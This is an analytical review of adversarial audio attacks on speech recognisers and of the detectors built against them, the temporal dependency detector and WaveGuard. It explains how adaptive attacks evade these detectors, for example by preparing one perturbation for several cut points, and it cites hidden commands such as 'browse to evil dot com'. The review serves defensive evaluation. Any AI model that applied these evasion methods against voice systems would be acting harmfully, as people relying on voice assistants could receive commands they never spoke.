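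A claim about detection performance has to state the distortion budget $\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ is large enough for at least one attack to work, $\text{AUC}^*(\varepsilon)$ can only fall or stay the same as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger budget gives the attacker more options. With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole recording with one of a real person saying the target phrase, which is ordinary speech and contains no perturbation to detect. A useful evaluation therefore shows how the result changes with distortion, and at what point a listener would notice the distortion.

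An adaptive attack is also one member of $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$, so its result is an upper bound too, but usually a much tighter one, because the attacker searches for clips with low scores instead of producing them by accident. Hussain and colleagues cite guidelines under which evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who keeps developing new attacks against the specific defence. This informally describes the infimum, but no real evaluator can carry out that search in full. A successful adaptive attack proves that the detector is weak at that budget, while a failed one may mean either that the detector is strong or that the attack was poorly designed or stopped too early. To rule out the second possibility, the defender would need a mathematical proof that covers every clip within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

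## The temporal dependency detector and its re-evaluation, 2018 to 2020

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), presented at ICLR in 2019, Yang, Li and colleagues proposed a detector for adversarial audio and tested it against both fixed and adaptive attacks. It did well against the fixed attacks, and they judged that it also withstood the adaptive ones. In 2020 another team evaded the detector every time, using a perturbation only slightly louder than the one they needed without the detector.

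### Transcribing the clip twice

Neighbouring stretches of speech are correlated, a property that Yang and colleagues call temporal dependency. If a recogniser receives only the first half of an ordinary sentence, it should return roughly the first half of the words. In a targeted attack, the attacker tunes the perturbation until the whole clip produces the target phrase, but half the clip need not produce half the phrase. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in most of these tests, also processes a clip both forwards and backwards, so removing the second half can change how it transcribes the first.

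The detector works in four steps:

1. Cut the clip at a fraction $k$ of its length, such as one half, and transcribe the opening part.
2. Transcribe the whole clip, and keep only the beginning of that text, up to the length of the first transcription.
3. Measure how far the two texts differ, usually by WER or CER.
4. Flag the clip if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the speaker says "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The recogniser transcribes the first half of the recording as "then good bye said the raps". One word in six differs from the start of the full transcription, a WER of 17%. The recogniser transcribes the whole altered clip as "hey google", but the first half alone as "he is". Neither word matches, so the WER is 100%. Two longer target phrases also give a WER of 100%. For one of them, "hey google please cancel my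 medical appointment", the recogniser transcribes the first half as "he goes cancer".

The method needs no retraining and works with any recogniser, but it has to transcribe part of each clip a second time. It also needs clips with several words. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on a collection of one-second recordings of single commands such as "stop" and "go", because a single word has too little temporal structure to compare.

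### Results on fixed attacks

For the main test, Yang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with recordings from two public collections. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, and Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of recorded speech. The clips last about four seconds on average. As a baseline, they trained a small recurrent neural network (an LSTM) to classify clips as benign or adversarial. Cutting each clip in half gave these AUCs:

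| Collection | LSTM baseline | Detector, WER | Detector, CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.712 | 0.936 | 0.916 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.645 | 0.930 | 0.933 |

They also tried the longest common prefix, which is the number of characters before the two texts first differ. It did worse, at 0.859 and 0.806. Moving the cut later helped a little on LibriSpeech. The best result was 0.969, using CER with the cut at four fifths.

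These figures come from small samples. Yang and colleagues attacked 50 recordings from each collection, although they also mention 100 from Common Voice when describing the set-up. If the AUC of 0.936 comes from 50 clips of each kind, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.89 to 0.99. With samples this small, the differences between WER and CER, or between cut points, are too small to mean much. The lead over the LSTM is large enough to be real, but the LSTM was a simple network trained for the comparison, not a published detector.

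The detector also flagged all 25 clips supplied by the designers of CommanderSong, an attack on Kaldi that hides commands in popular songs. With no misses in 25 clips, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. Yang and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for unaltered songs either, so readers cannot tell whether the detector would flag any song, since a recogniser might transcribe singing over music inconsistently even without tampering.

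### The designers' own adaptive tests

Yang and colleagues had good reason to test their detector on more than fixed clips, because they had seen other defences fail. In the same study, they tried to remove perturbations by rounding the audio samples to a coarser scale. On fixed LibriSpeech clips, this reduced the WER against the speaker's real words from 102.8% to 29.1%. When they adapted the attack to the rounding, it produced the target phrase 98% of the time, although the perturbation became much louder, with a relative distortion of −11 dB instead of −36 dB.

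They then designed three adaptive attacks on the detector. The first altered only the opening part of the clip and succeeded on 2% of 50 recordings from each collection. The second attacked the opening and the rest of the clip separately and joined them, but the joined clip no longer produced the target phrase. These two attacks almost always failed to fool the recogniser, so there were almost no successful adversarial clips on which to test the detector.

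The third attack, called the combination attack, used a single perturbation optimised to make the whole clip transcribe as the target phrase and the opening part transcribe as the beginning of that phrase. This worked much better when the attacker knew where the defender would cut the clip. When both cut it at the halfway point, the AUC fell to 0.607 by WER and 0.518 by CER, little better than chance. When the defender instead chose the cut at random for each clip, between 20% and 80% of its length, the AUC recovered to 0.889 by WER.

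Yang and colleagues concluded that the detector resists adaptive attacks, and that the random version looks robust in every case they tried. Their appendix gives a less reassuring picture. It includes attackers who prepared for several cut points at once, with these AUCs by WER:

| Attacker's cut points | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
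| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

Against the random version, the attack gets stronger with every cut point the attacker adds. The AUC falls from 0.889 to 0.734, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors with 50 clips of each kind. The fall by CER is smaller, from 0.882 to 0.801, but also continues at every step. Yang and colleagues observe that the attack gets weaker as cut points are added, but that is true only in the middle column, where the defender always cuts at one half and the extra cut points don't help the attacker. Their main summary of the adaptive tests gives 0.873 for the random version, from the last row, though a stronger attack in the same table reduced it to 0.734.

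They also measured how loud the adaptive attacks on rounding and similar defences had to be, but gave no such figures for the combination attack. Their results therefore don't show how much extra distortion an attacker needs to evade the detector.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all had been published with adaptive evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated or substantially weakened all thirteen. The temporal dependency detector was the only audio defence among them.

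They thought Yang and colleagues' evaluation was extensive and the combination attack was almost exactly the right one, but the attack's success rate made them suspicious. Yang and colleagues had set no limit on distortion, yet the attack sometimes failed to fool the detector. An attack without such a limit should always succeed eventually, if only by adding enough noise to mask the original recording. A genuine recording of the target phrase would pass the detector like other real speech, so clips that fool it exist. If an unlimited attack doesn't find one, its search is faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the detector is strong.

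Tramèr and colleagues could not find the exact fault because Yang and colleagues had not released the code for their attack. They suspected the balance between the search's two goals, or a bug in the complicated software underlying the attack. Their own version kept the same general idea and balance, but they implemented it more carefully and prepared each clip for several cut points at once. They used it against the random version of the detector, which they considered the hardest to beat.

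The new attack produced the target phrase and passed the detector every time. The re-evaluation uses distortion rather than success rate to measure the detector's strength, because an attack with no limit on distortion should reach 100% success. The median peak change was 46 on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an attack on the undefended recogniser. The attacker therefore had to make the perturbation 12% larger, or about 1 dB louder, to evade the detector.

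Tramèr and colleagues give no AUC, but their stopping rule implies that it is at most 0.5 at the cut points they prepared for. They accepted an adversarial clip only when the transcription of its opening part exactly matched the start of the full transcription, which is a score of zero. No benign clip can score lower, so an adversarial clip can tie with a benign one but never outscore it, and ties count half towards the AUC. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, since a detector can only flag a score of zero by flagging every clip.

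Choosing the cut point at random did little to protect the detector. Clips prepared for three cut points also passed at the points in between, probably because moving the cut slightly leaves most of the transcription unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues conclude more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defence whose design doesn't depend on it in a principled way.

### Attacks that didn't include the detector in their search

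An attacker can sometimes evade the temporal dependency detector without including it in the search for an adversarial clip. When Abdullah and colleagues tested the detector on clips from their Kenansville attack, it did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.527 on 266 altered clips and 534 benign ones. They left out the roughly 20% of altered clips that produced no transcription. The detector would have scored these clips zero, because two empty transcriptions match perfectly, so including them would have lowered the AUC further.

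A likely explanation is that the attack makes the recogniser mistranscribe each stretch of speech independently. A word transcribed wrongly in the first half then stays the same whether or not the second half follows. The detector flags text that doesn't fit the sound locally, which is typical of a forced phrase but not of this kind of error. However, Abdullah and colleagues used Google's recogniser and a different speech collection, so the attack isn't the only difference between the 0.936 and 0.527 results.

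Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, knew about the detector but didn't include its check in their search. They kept the perturbation in proportion to the loudness of the speech at each moment, partly to make it less noticeable to listeners, and expected this to preserve the structure that the detector looks for. When the audio was cut at one half, the detector's AUC was 0.524 by WER and 0.507 by CER. For the target "transfer to bob ten dollars", the first half of the audio was transcribed as "transfer to bob".

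Their results vary with the cut point, with an AUC by WER of 0.770 at two thirds and 0.573 at three quarters. Zhang and colleagues attacked Wav2letter+, a convolutional network that computes each output from a limited window of sound. Cutting off the end of a clip should disturb its beginning less than it does in DeepSpeech, so even ordinary attacks might be harder to detect on Wav2letter+. Zhang and colleagues' figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack match Yang and colleagues' LibriSpeech results on DeepSpeech, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new attack from that of the new recogniser.

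### Do fixed-attack results deserve prominence?

Tramèr and colleagues recommend that researchers focus their evaluations solely on adaptive attacks and report non-adaptive results in an appendix, to show that simple attacks are not enough to break the defence. They regard tests against earlier attacks as only a useful sanity check, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

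Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already taken a stricter position in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small, replaceable secret becomes public. Under this rule, a defence may rely on keeping secret a cut point that is redrawn for each clip, but not on hiding the existence of the detector.

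One of the same researchers co-wrote the best-known argument for testing with fixed attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for images, starting each evaluation with a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detector. They reasoned that a detector that fails this test will also fail harder ones, since an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the same attack. Six of the ten did significantly worse against this attack than their designers had believed. On a set of small colour photographs, one type of detector had to flag 40% of the benign images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones.

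Passing the test meant much less. On handwritten digits, one of these detectors caught 98.5% of the fixed adversarial images, but an attack on the defended model then succeeded every time with about 10% more distortion. Almost the same thing happened to the temporal dependency detector three years later.

Other researchers took the 2017 paper as support for evaluating defences against attackers unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues write that its authors regret not having made their purpose clear, and ask people to stop citing it to justify such evaluations. The practice continued, though often alongside stronger tests. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) defines one attacker who doesn't know about the defence and another who knows it completely, and cites Carlini and others for both.

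Yang and colleagues' own study illustrates the screening argument. They had also tried to remove the perturbation with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the audio. The WER against the true text was still 99.4% on fixed LibriSpeech clips, so they could reject the autoencoder without an adaptive attack and focus on adaptive attacks against the other defences.

Results from fixed attacks also help to show whether an adaptive attack is any good. When reviewing an image defence, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers' adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence, and took this as a sign that the adaptive attack was badly built. Yang and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. When the attacker prepared for a cut at one half and the defender cut at two thirds, the AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.930 for the fixed attack at the same cut. The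 difference is within sampling error, but the attacker gained nothing by adapting. Without the fixed result, 0.957 would look like evidence of a robust detector.

Many attackers may simply run published code, and a detector that stops them has some value even if an expert could evade it. How much value depends on how common such attackers are, which nobody knows. The number of published attacks also keeps growing. In 2018, this detector mostly caught the published attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues then released code for an attack designed to evade it, which people with no expertise have been able to start from since 2020.

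## WaveGuard against four fixed attacks

WaveGuard, which Hussain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, transcribes each clip twice, as the temporal dependency detector does, but it alters the whole clip instead of cutting it short. Yang and colleagues had already tried some of the same alterations, rounding and down-sampling, to recover the speaker's real words, with poor results. Hussain and colleagues tried only to detect that the text had changed, which is easier.

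WaveGuard made almost no mistakes against three of the four fixed attacks, but did worse against the fourth, the universal attack. The results for two of the attacks are hard to interpret because many of the clips never fooled the recogniser.

### The detection rule and the five transformations

Let $C(x)$ be the recogniser's transcription of a clip $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the same clip after a transformation. WaveGuard flags the clip if

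$$\text{CER}\big(C(x),\, C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where $t$ is the threshold. The CER here divides by the length of the longer text, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. The transformation has to be strong enough to break a perturbation but mild enough to leave ordinary speech readable. Hussain and colleagues tested five.

Down-sampling reduces the clip from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, and interpolation then fills in the missing samples. A recording with 6,000 samples per second cannot contain frequencies above 3,000 Hz, so the clip loses any part of the perturbation above that limit. The published results give the rate as "6000 kHz", which must be an error for 6,000 Hz, because 6,000 kHz is 375 times the original rate.

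Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels (6 bits) instead of 65,536 (16 bits). If the levels are evenly spaced, they lie 1,024 apart on the 16-bit scale. A perturbation of 100 then disappears in roughly nine samples out of ten. In the rest, it moves the sample to the next level, a change of 1,024. Quantisation therefore replaces the attacker's carefully chosen adjustments with fewer, larger and cruder ones.

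Shelf filtering turns down the highest and lowest frequencies in a clip without removing them. The filter finds the spectral centroid of each frame, the frequency around which its energy balances, and takes the median over all frames. It then reduces everything above 1.5 times that median and everything below a tenth of it, apparently by 30 dB, which leaves about a thirtieth of the amplitude. A clip with a median centroid of 2,000 Hz would keep frequencies from 200 to 3,000 Hz at full strength.

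Mel-spectrogram inversion converts a clip to a mel spectrogram and then back to audio. It computes how much energy each short frame holds at each frequency, discards the phase (the timing of each wave within the frame) and merges the frequencies into 80 mel bands. To rebuild the waveform, it estimates the energy at each original frequency from the bands and guesses the phase. Hussain and colleagues found that these two estimation steps distort the audio enough to change the features that the recogniser then computes, even though many recognisers also use mel bands, which might be expected to preserve the perturbation.

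Linear predictive coding (LPC) comes from speech compression. It treats the voice as a source of sound, the vocal cords, passing through a filter, the vocal tract. Within each 25-millisecond window, it predicts every sample from the 20 before it:

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

A least-squares fit gives the coefficients $a_k$, which describe the filter, and $e(n)$ is the prediction error. WaveGuard keeps the coefficients, discards $e(n)$ and feeds random noise through the filter instead. Each window holds 400 samples at 16 kHz, which WaveGuard reconstructs from 20 coefficients and the noise. A perturbation can therefore affect the output only by changing the coefficients, which carry the phonetic content of the speech.

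WaveGuard does not require retraining the recogniser, but it must transcribe every clip a second time. On an ordinary server processor, DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds per clip, while the transformations took between 0.001 seconds for quantisation and 0.78 seconds for LPC. Running both transcriptions in parallel would add little delay, but it would still double the transcription work.

### Test clips, settings and thresholds

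Hussain and colleagues used the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set, which Carlini and Wagner had also attacked. They made 100 adversarial clips with each of four attacks. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and the universal attack, with its peak capped at 400, against DeepSpeech. They used the psychoacoustic attack and its robust version against Lingvo. For the three targeted attacks, they picked each clip's target at random from four phrases, including "browse to evil dot com" and "hey google".

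Four of the transformations have a strength setting, such as the number of bits or mel bands. Hussain and colleagues tried several values of each and used the AUC on Carlini and Wagner's attack to choose one. For most transformations, the AUC was highest at a middle strength. Weak settings left the perturbation intact, and very strong ones garbled benign speech too. Mel inversion worked over a wide range of settings.

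The WaveGuard paper mentions no separate clips for this search, so the search probably used the 100 test clips, which would bias the results upwards. The bias is probably small for Carlini and Wagner's attack, because shelf filtering used fixed parameters without a search and its AUC against it still rounds to 1.00.

They did use separate clips to set the thresholds. They took 50 other recordings and attacked each one with both of the attacks for the recogniser in question, which gave 100 benign-adversarial pairs per recogniser. For each transformation, they then kept the threshold with the best accuracy on those pairs:

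| Transformation | Setting | Threshold, DeepSpeech | Threshold, Lingvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down- and up-sampling | 6,000 Hz | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Quantisation | 6 bits | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Shelf filtering | fixed | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 80 bands | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| LPC | 20 coefficients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The test therefore used a threshold for each attack that had already been fitted to that attack. A real operator would face unfamiliar attacks with a threshold fitted to old ones, and the accuracy figures don't cover that case. The thresholds are also imprecise, since each is based on only 50 different benign recordings. The two quantisation thresholds, 0.44 and 0.26, are far apart, which suggests that an operator who changes recogniser would need to set a new threshold.

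### Results

Each cell gives the AUC and then the detection accuracy:

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Universal | Psychoacoustic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down- and up-sampling | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 88% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| Quantisation | 0.99, 98.5% | 0.92, 88% | 1.00, 99% | 0.93, 95% |
| Shelf filtering | 1.00, 99.5% | 0.92, 86% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
| Mel inversion | 1.00, 100% | 0.97, 92% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |
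| LPC | 1.00, 100% | 0.91, 83% | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 100% |

WaveGuard's AUC on the targeted attacks ranges from 0.93 to 1.00, and 13 of the 15 values are 1.00. The temporal dependency detector, also tested with DeepSpeech and Common Voice, had an AUC of 0.936 using WER against Carlini and Wagner's attack, so WaveGuard looks like a clear improvement against that attack.

The results can't show which transformation is best against targeted attacks. An AUC printed as 1.00 may be anything from 0.995 up, which allows as many as 50 of the 10,000 benign-adversarial pairs to be in the wrong order. The accuracies don't settle it either, because in a test set of 200 clips the gap between 98.5% and 100% is only three clips. If those three are the only clips on which two transformations disagree, there is a 25% probability that all three would favour the same transformation by chance.

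The universal attack separates the five transformations slightly. Mel inversion has the highest AUC, 0.97, which by Hanley and McNeil's formula is 2.1 to 2.4 standard errors above the other four, even before allowing for the shared clips. The differences among the other four are noise.

Making a fixed attack louder didn't help it evade WaveGuard. Hussain and colleagues scaled up Carlini and Wagner's perturbations to peaks between 1,000 and 8,000, and tested mel inversion and LPC on them. At 8,000, the perturbation's peak was only 5.4 dB below that of the speech. DeepSpeech still returned the target phrase from the unfiltered clips, but not after either transformation, and the AUC stayed at 0.99 at every level. To evade WaveGuard, an attacker has to change the shape of the perturbation, as the adaptive attack in the same study does.

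#### Reading the miss rate from the accuracies

Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, but the two can be separated here. For each transformation, both attacks on DeepSpeech use the same 100 benign clips and the same threshold, so they have the same false alarms. With down-sampling, mel inversion and LPC, accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's attack was 100%, so there were no false alarms and every error on the universal attack was a miss. LPC was 83% accurate on the universal attack, which is 34 errors in 200 clips, so it missed 34 of the 100 adversarial clips, while mel inversion missed 16.

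A miss rate of a third is much worse than "83% accurate" sounds, though the lack of false alarms is reassuring. Hussain and colleagues also report that the detector catches a very high share of clips from Carlini and Wagner's attack and the psychoacoustic attack at an FPR of zero. With only 100 benign clips, the true FPR could still be about 3%. LPC's threshold may also have been too high. If there was a gap between the highest benign score and the threshold, a lower threshold would have caught more of the 34 missed clips without rejecting any benign clips in the test.

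### Failed attacks in the test set

Hussain and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's attack and the psychoacoustic attack succeeded on every clip. The universal attack succeeded on 81%, where success meant a character error rate above 0.5 between the original and adversarial transcriptions. The robust attack succeeded on 47%. WaveGuard's results therefore depend on whether the evaluators counted clips on which an attack failed as adversarial.

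WaveGuard's test sets probably included clips on which the attack had failed. The paper describes making 100 pairs of clips for each targeted attack and mentions no step for removing failures. The instructions for the released code, *WaveGuard Defense* (2020), compute the AUC over whole folders of benign and attacked clips, also without such a step. The accuracies reported for the universal attack also suggest that failures were kept. Removing the 19 failed clips would leave 81 adversarial and 100 benign clips, and no number of correct labels out of 181 gives 88.0%, 86.0%, 92.0% or 83.0%. All four are possible with 200 clips. This isn't proof, because these values may have been rounded to whole percentages, but the same table also gives 98.5% and 99.5%, which makes such rounding less likely.

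If the failures are in the test set, they could account for many of the misses on the universal attack. Where an attack barely changes the transcription, there is little for the detector to notice, and letting the clip through does little harm. The accuracies and the 81% success rate together limit how many successful attacks each transformation can have missed:

| Transformation | Universal clips missed, of 100 | Successful attacks missed, of 81 |
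|---|---|---|
| Mel inversion | 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Quantisation | 21 to 24 | 2 to 24 |
| Down- and up-sampling | 24 | 5 to 24 |
| Shelf filtering | 27 or 28 | 8 to 28 |
| LPC | 34 | 15 to 34 |

The low end of each range is the figure if as many of the misses as possible were failed clips, and the high end is the figure if none were. Mel inversion may have caught every universal attack that worked, but LPC missed at least 15 of the 81.

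The universal attack was also weaker than it could have been. Hussain and colleagues computed the perturbation on the same 100 clips they tested it on, which should favour the attack, and capped its peak at 400. Yet it succeeded less often than Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation, which worked on 89% of unseen clips with a cap of 300. Calculating the CER by dividing by the length of the longer text makes 0.5 harder to exceed, which may explain some of the difference.

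Four of the transformations were 100% accurate against the robust attack, so they flagged every adversarial clip, including all the successful ones. The failed attacks don't inflate that result, but they weaken the evidence for it. With no misses in 47 successful attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, compared with 3% for 100 successful attacks.

Quantisation is more worrying because it missed between eight and ten clips from the robust attack. Its accuracy of 95% on that attack means ten errors, and its results on the psychoacoustic attack show that at most two of those were false alarms. If all the missed clips were successful attacks, it missed between 17% and 21% of the attacks that worked. In one of the published sample transcriptions, the attack makes Lingvo output "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and after quantisation the recogniser returns "hey de laggle cancel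 my medical appointment". Turning one into the other takes 6 edits, and the longer text has 43 characters, so the score is 0.14. This is below the threshold of 0.26, so the detector would let the clip through with the attacker's command almost intact.

The 47% figure is ambiguous. Hussain and colleagues call it similar to the success rate Qin and colleagues reported after simulated room reverberation. If Hussain and colleagues also measured theirs after reverberation, more than 47 of the clips may have worked when fed directly to the recogniser, which is how the detection test used them.

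### Why the universal attack is harder to detect

Hussain and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the universal attack to its goal. The universal attack only distorts the speaker's sentence, while a targeted attack replaces the sentence with an unrelated phrase.

The rule for edit distances shows why this matters. Write $\text{ED}$ for the edit distance and $x'$ for the adversarial version of $x$. Going from one text to another by way of a third can never take fewer edits than going directly, so

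$$\text{ED}\big(C(x'), C(g(x'))\big) \;\le\; \text{ED}\big(C(x'), C(x)\big) + \text{ED}\big(C(x), C(g(x'))\big)$$

The left side is the detector's score before dividing by length. The first term on the right is how much the attack changed the transcription, and the second is how much of that change remains after the transformation. If the transformation restores the original text perfectly, the second term is zero and the score equals the first term. An attack that changes the transcription only slightly therefore gets a low score even when the transformation works as intended.

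With a target such as "browse to evil dot com", the first term is large for almost any recording. The universal attack leaves some of the original transcript in place. In one example, it turns "why didn't i call you back" into "there ae little ied ne callyuack", which still contains most of "call you back". Hussain and colleagues compared the average CER before and after each transformation for benign and adversarial clips. The gap between benign and adversarial clips was widest for the psychoacoustic attack, narrower for Carlini and Wagner's and generally narrowest for the universal attack.

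If this explanation is right, a targeted attack should also be hard to detect when its target resembles the original sentence. Wu and Rajan (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Catch Me If You Can*. Their own untargeted attacks change only the parts of a recording that are masked by louder sounds, either raising them to the edge of audibility or deleting them. These attacks leave much of the sentence intact, with an average WER of 0.39 to 0.44 on DeepSpeech. For comparison, Wu and Rajan also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on Common Voice clips, using the faulty transcriptions from their own attacks as target phrases. WaveGuard's AUC on those clips was 0.67.

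The attack, recogniser and speech collection were the same as in Hussain and colleagues' test, where the AUC was 0.99 or 1.00. The main known difference is the target. Wu and Rajan don't name the transformation they used, so a poor choice of settings could also have contributed, but all five transformations did well in the original test. Wu and Rajan suggest that WaveGuard caught Carlini and Wagner's clips more often than their own because Carlini and Wagner's attack adds noise. The added noise can't explain why the same attack was so much easier to detect in the original study.

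WaveGuard's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56 on Wu and Rajan's own attacks and 0.65 on the Kenansville attack. None of these attacks included WaveGuard in its search. Wu and Rajan count any change in the transcription as a success, so many of their clips cause only small errors, such as a misspelt word, and failing to detect these does little harm.

Small edits can still be harmful. Suppose a speaker says "do not open the door" and an attacker makes the recogniser return "do now open the door". If the transformation restores the original sentence, only one character in 20 changes, so the score is 0.05, far below every threshold that Hussain and colleagues chose. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would flag any benign clip in which the transformation changes a couple of letters. They did not test this kind of attack, because all four of their target phrases were unrelated to the recordings.

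The frequencies in a perturbation also affect how easily it is detected. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) designed a universal perturbation that stays within the frequencies of the speech itself, so that filters cannot easily remove it. They tested it on a classifier of one-second commands, using a detector that compares the classifier's outputs before and after a transformation. The detector's AUC for this perturbation was between 0.52 and 0.60 across four transformations. With MP3 compression, it was 0.60, against 0.92 for an ordinary universal perturbation. Universality alone therefore does not make a perturbation hard to detect.

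Failed attacks also make this result harder to interpret. At the loudness used in the detection test, Coda and colleagues' perturbation changed only about 30% to 37% of the classifier's correct answers. They compared 800 benign inputs with 800 adversarial ones and don't mention removing the failed attacks. If most of the adversarial inputs left the classifier's answer unchanged, an AUC near 0.5 partly reflects those failures.

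### Neural codecs as the transformation

Later researchers have replaced these transformations with neural audio codecs, networks trained to compress sound. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (2024) used one to detect attacks on systems that check a speaker's identity. The reasoning is that a codec keeps only the essential information in a recording, so it should discard a perturbation too faint to hear.

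Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed each clip through a codec and measured the WER of the resulting transcription against the correct text. They didn't build a detector, so their figures measure how well a codec restores the speech, not how well it helps to flag an attack.

A codec's encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors. The codec replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook, then uses a second codebook to approximate the remaining error, and so on. A decoder rebuilds the audio from the chosen entries. Using fewer codebooks compresses the sound more heavily, which may remove more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32 in three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi. They used two recognisers,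 Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, with recordings from LibriSpeech.

All three attacks were untargeted and had white-box access to the recogniser, but they treated the codec differently. The first, ordinary PGD, ignored it. The other two were adaptive, meaning that they tried to cause errors in the transcription after the codec. This is difficult because the codec chooses the nearest codebook entry, and a tiny change to the audio usually leaves that choice the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

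One adaptive attack, BPDA+EOT, gets around this by pretending, when it computes gradients, that the codec returns its input unchanged. The other, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces the choice of a single entry with a weighted average of all of them. For a vector $r$ and codebook entries $e_j$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - e_j\|^2 / \tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|r - e_\ell\|^2 / \tau)}$$

When $\tau$ is large, many entries contribute and the gradient is informative. As $\tau$ shrinks, the average approaches the codec's real choice. The attack starts with $\tau$ at about 1.0 and lowers it to 0.1. Prescott and colleagues then test the finished clip on the unmodified codec.

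The codecs did well against PGD. The table gives Whisper's WER, which was 5.3% on clean speech without a codec. The perturbation's peak is expressed as a fraction of the speech's peak, so 0.001 is −60 dB.

| Defence | PGD, peak 0.001 | BPDA+EOT, peak 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

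Without any defence, PGD at a peak of 0.001 raised the WER to 38.5%. All the codecs undid most of this damage, and the neural codecs did better than the conventional MP3 and Opus. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus raised the WER from 10.1% without a defence to about 17%, while the neural codecs lowered it to between 5.2% and 6.3%. Against PGD, an intermediate number of codebooks often gave the fewest errors.

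The neural codecs appear to do even better in the right-hand column, which should raise suspicion. BPDA+EOT took the codec into account and could use a perturbation five times as large, yet it did less damage than an attack that didn't account for the codec. Tramèr and colleagues treat this kind of result as a sign of a badly built attack. Prescott and colleagues checked how far each attack had moved its objective, and found that BPDA+EOT had made little progress while SoftVQ-PGD had made much more.

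SoftVQ-PGD also caused many more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. The advantage of a moderate number largely disappeared, and the WER usually fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, except for DAC with Whisper. A developer who tuned the codec against PGD would have picked a setting whose advantage depended on the attack. Even SoftVQ-PGD isn't the worst case, because Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for $\tau$ instead of tuning it to each codec.

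A recent test of WaveGuard itself also measured cleaning rather than detection. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) used WaveGuard to clean clips before Whisper transcribed them. Adversarial clips made on one version of Whisper still produced a WER of 54.75% on a smaller version after cleaning, while people who transcribed the clips by ear had a WER of 5.47%. The cleaning recovered the speech poorly, but the WER doesn't measure how often WaveGuard would detect the clips. WaveGuard compares a clip's transcriptions before and after a transformation, so it can flag the clip if they differ, even when both are wrong. To evade detection, an attacker has to make the two transcriptions agree, and none of Prescott and colleagues' three attacks tried to do that.

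## WaveGuard against an attacker who knows the defence

To get past WaveGuard, an attacker needs a clip that is transcribed as the target phrase both before and after the transformation. The two transcriptions then agree, and the detector accepts the clip. The four fixed attacks were not designed to do this, so Hussain and colleagues designed one that was and ran it against each of their five transformations. It defeated three of them with perturbations that were quieter, relative to the speech, than the background noise in a quiet room. Defeating the other two, Mel inversion and LPC, required much louder perturbations.

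The attacker in this test knew everything about the defence, including the recogniser (DeepSpeech), the exact transformation and even the random noise that LPC feeds through its filter. The test used the same 100 Common Voice recordings, and the target phrases were again unrelated to what the speakers said. Hussain and colleagues kept the thresholds they had fitted to the fixed attacks.

### AUC before and after

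The attacker could at first change each sample by up to 500 on the 16-bit scale. Carlini and Wagner's attack is the closest fixed comparison, because it has the same recogniser, recordings and kind of goal:

| Transformation | AUC, fixed attack | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
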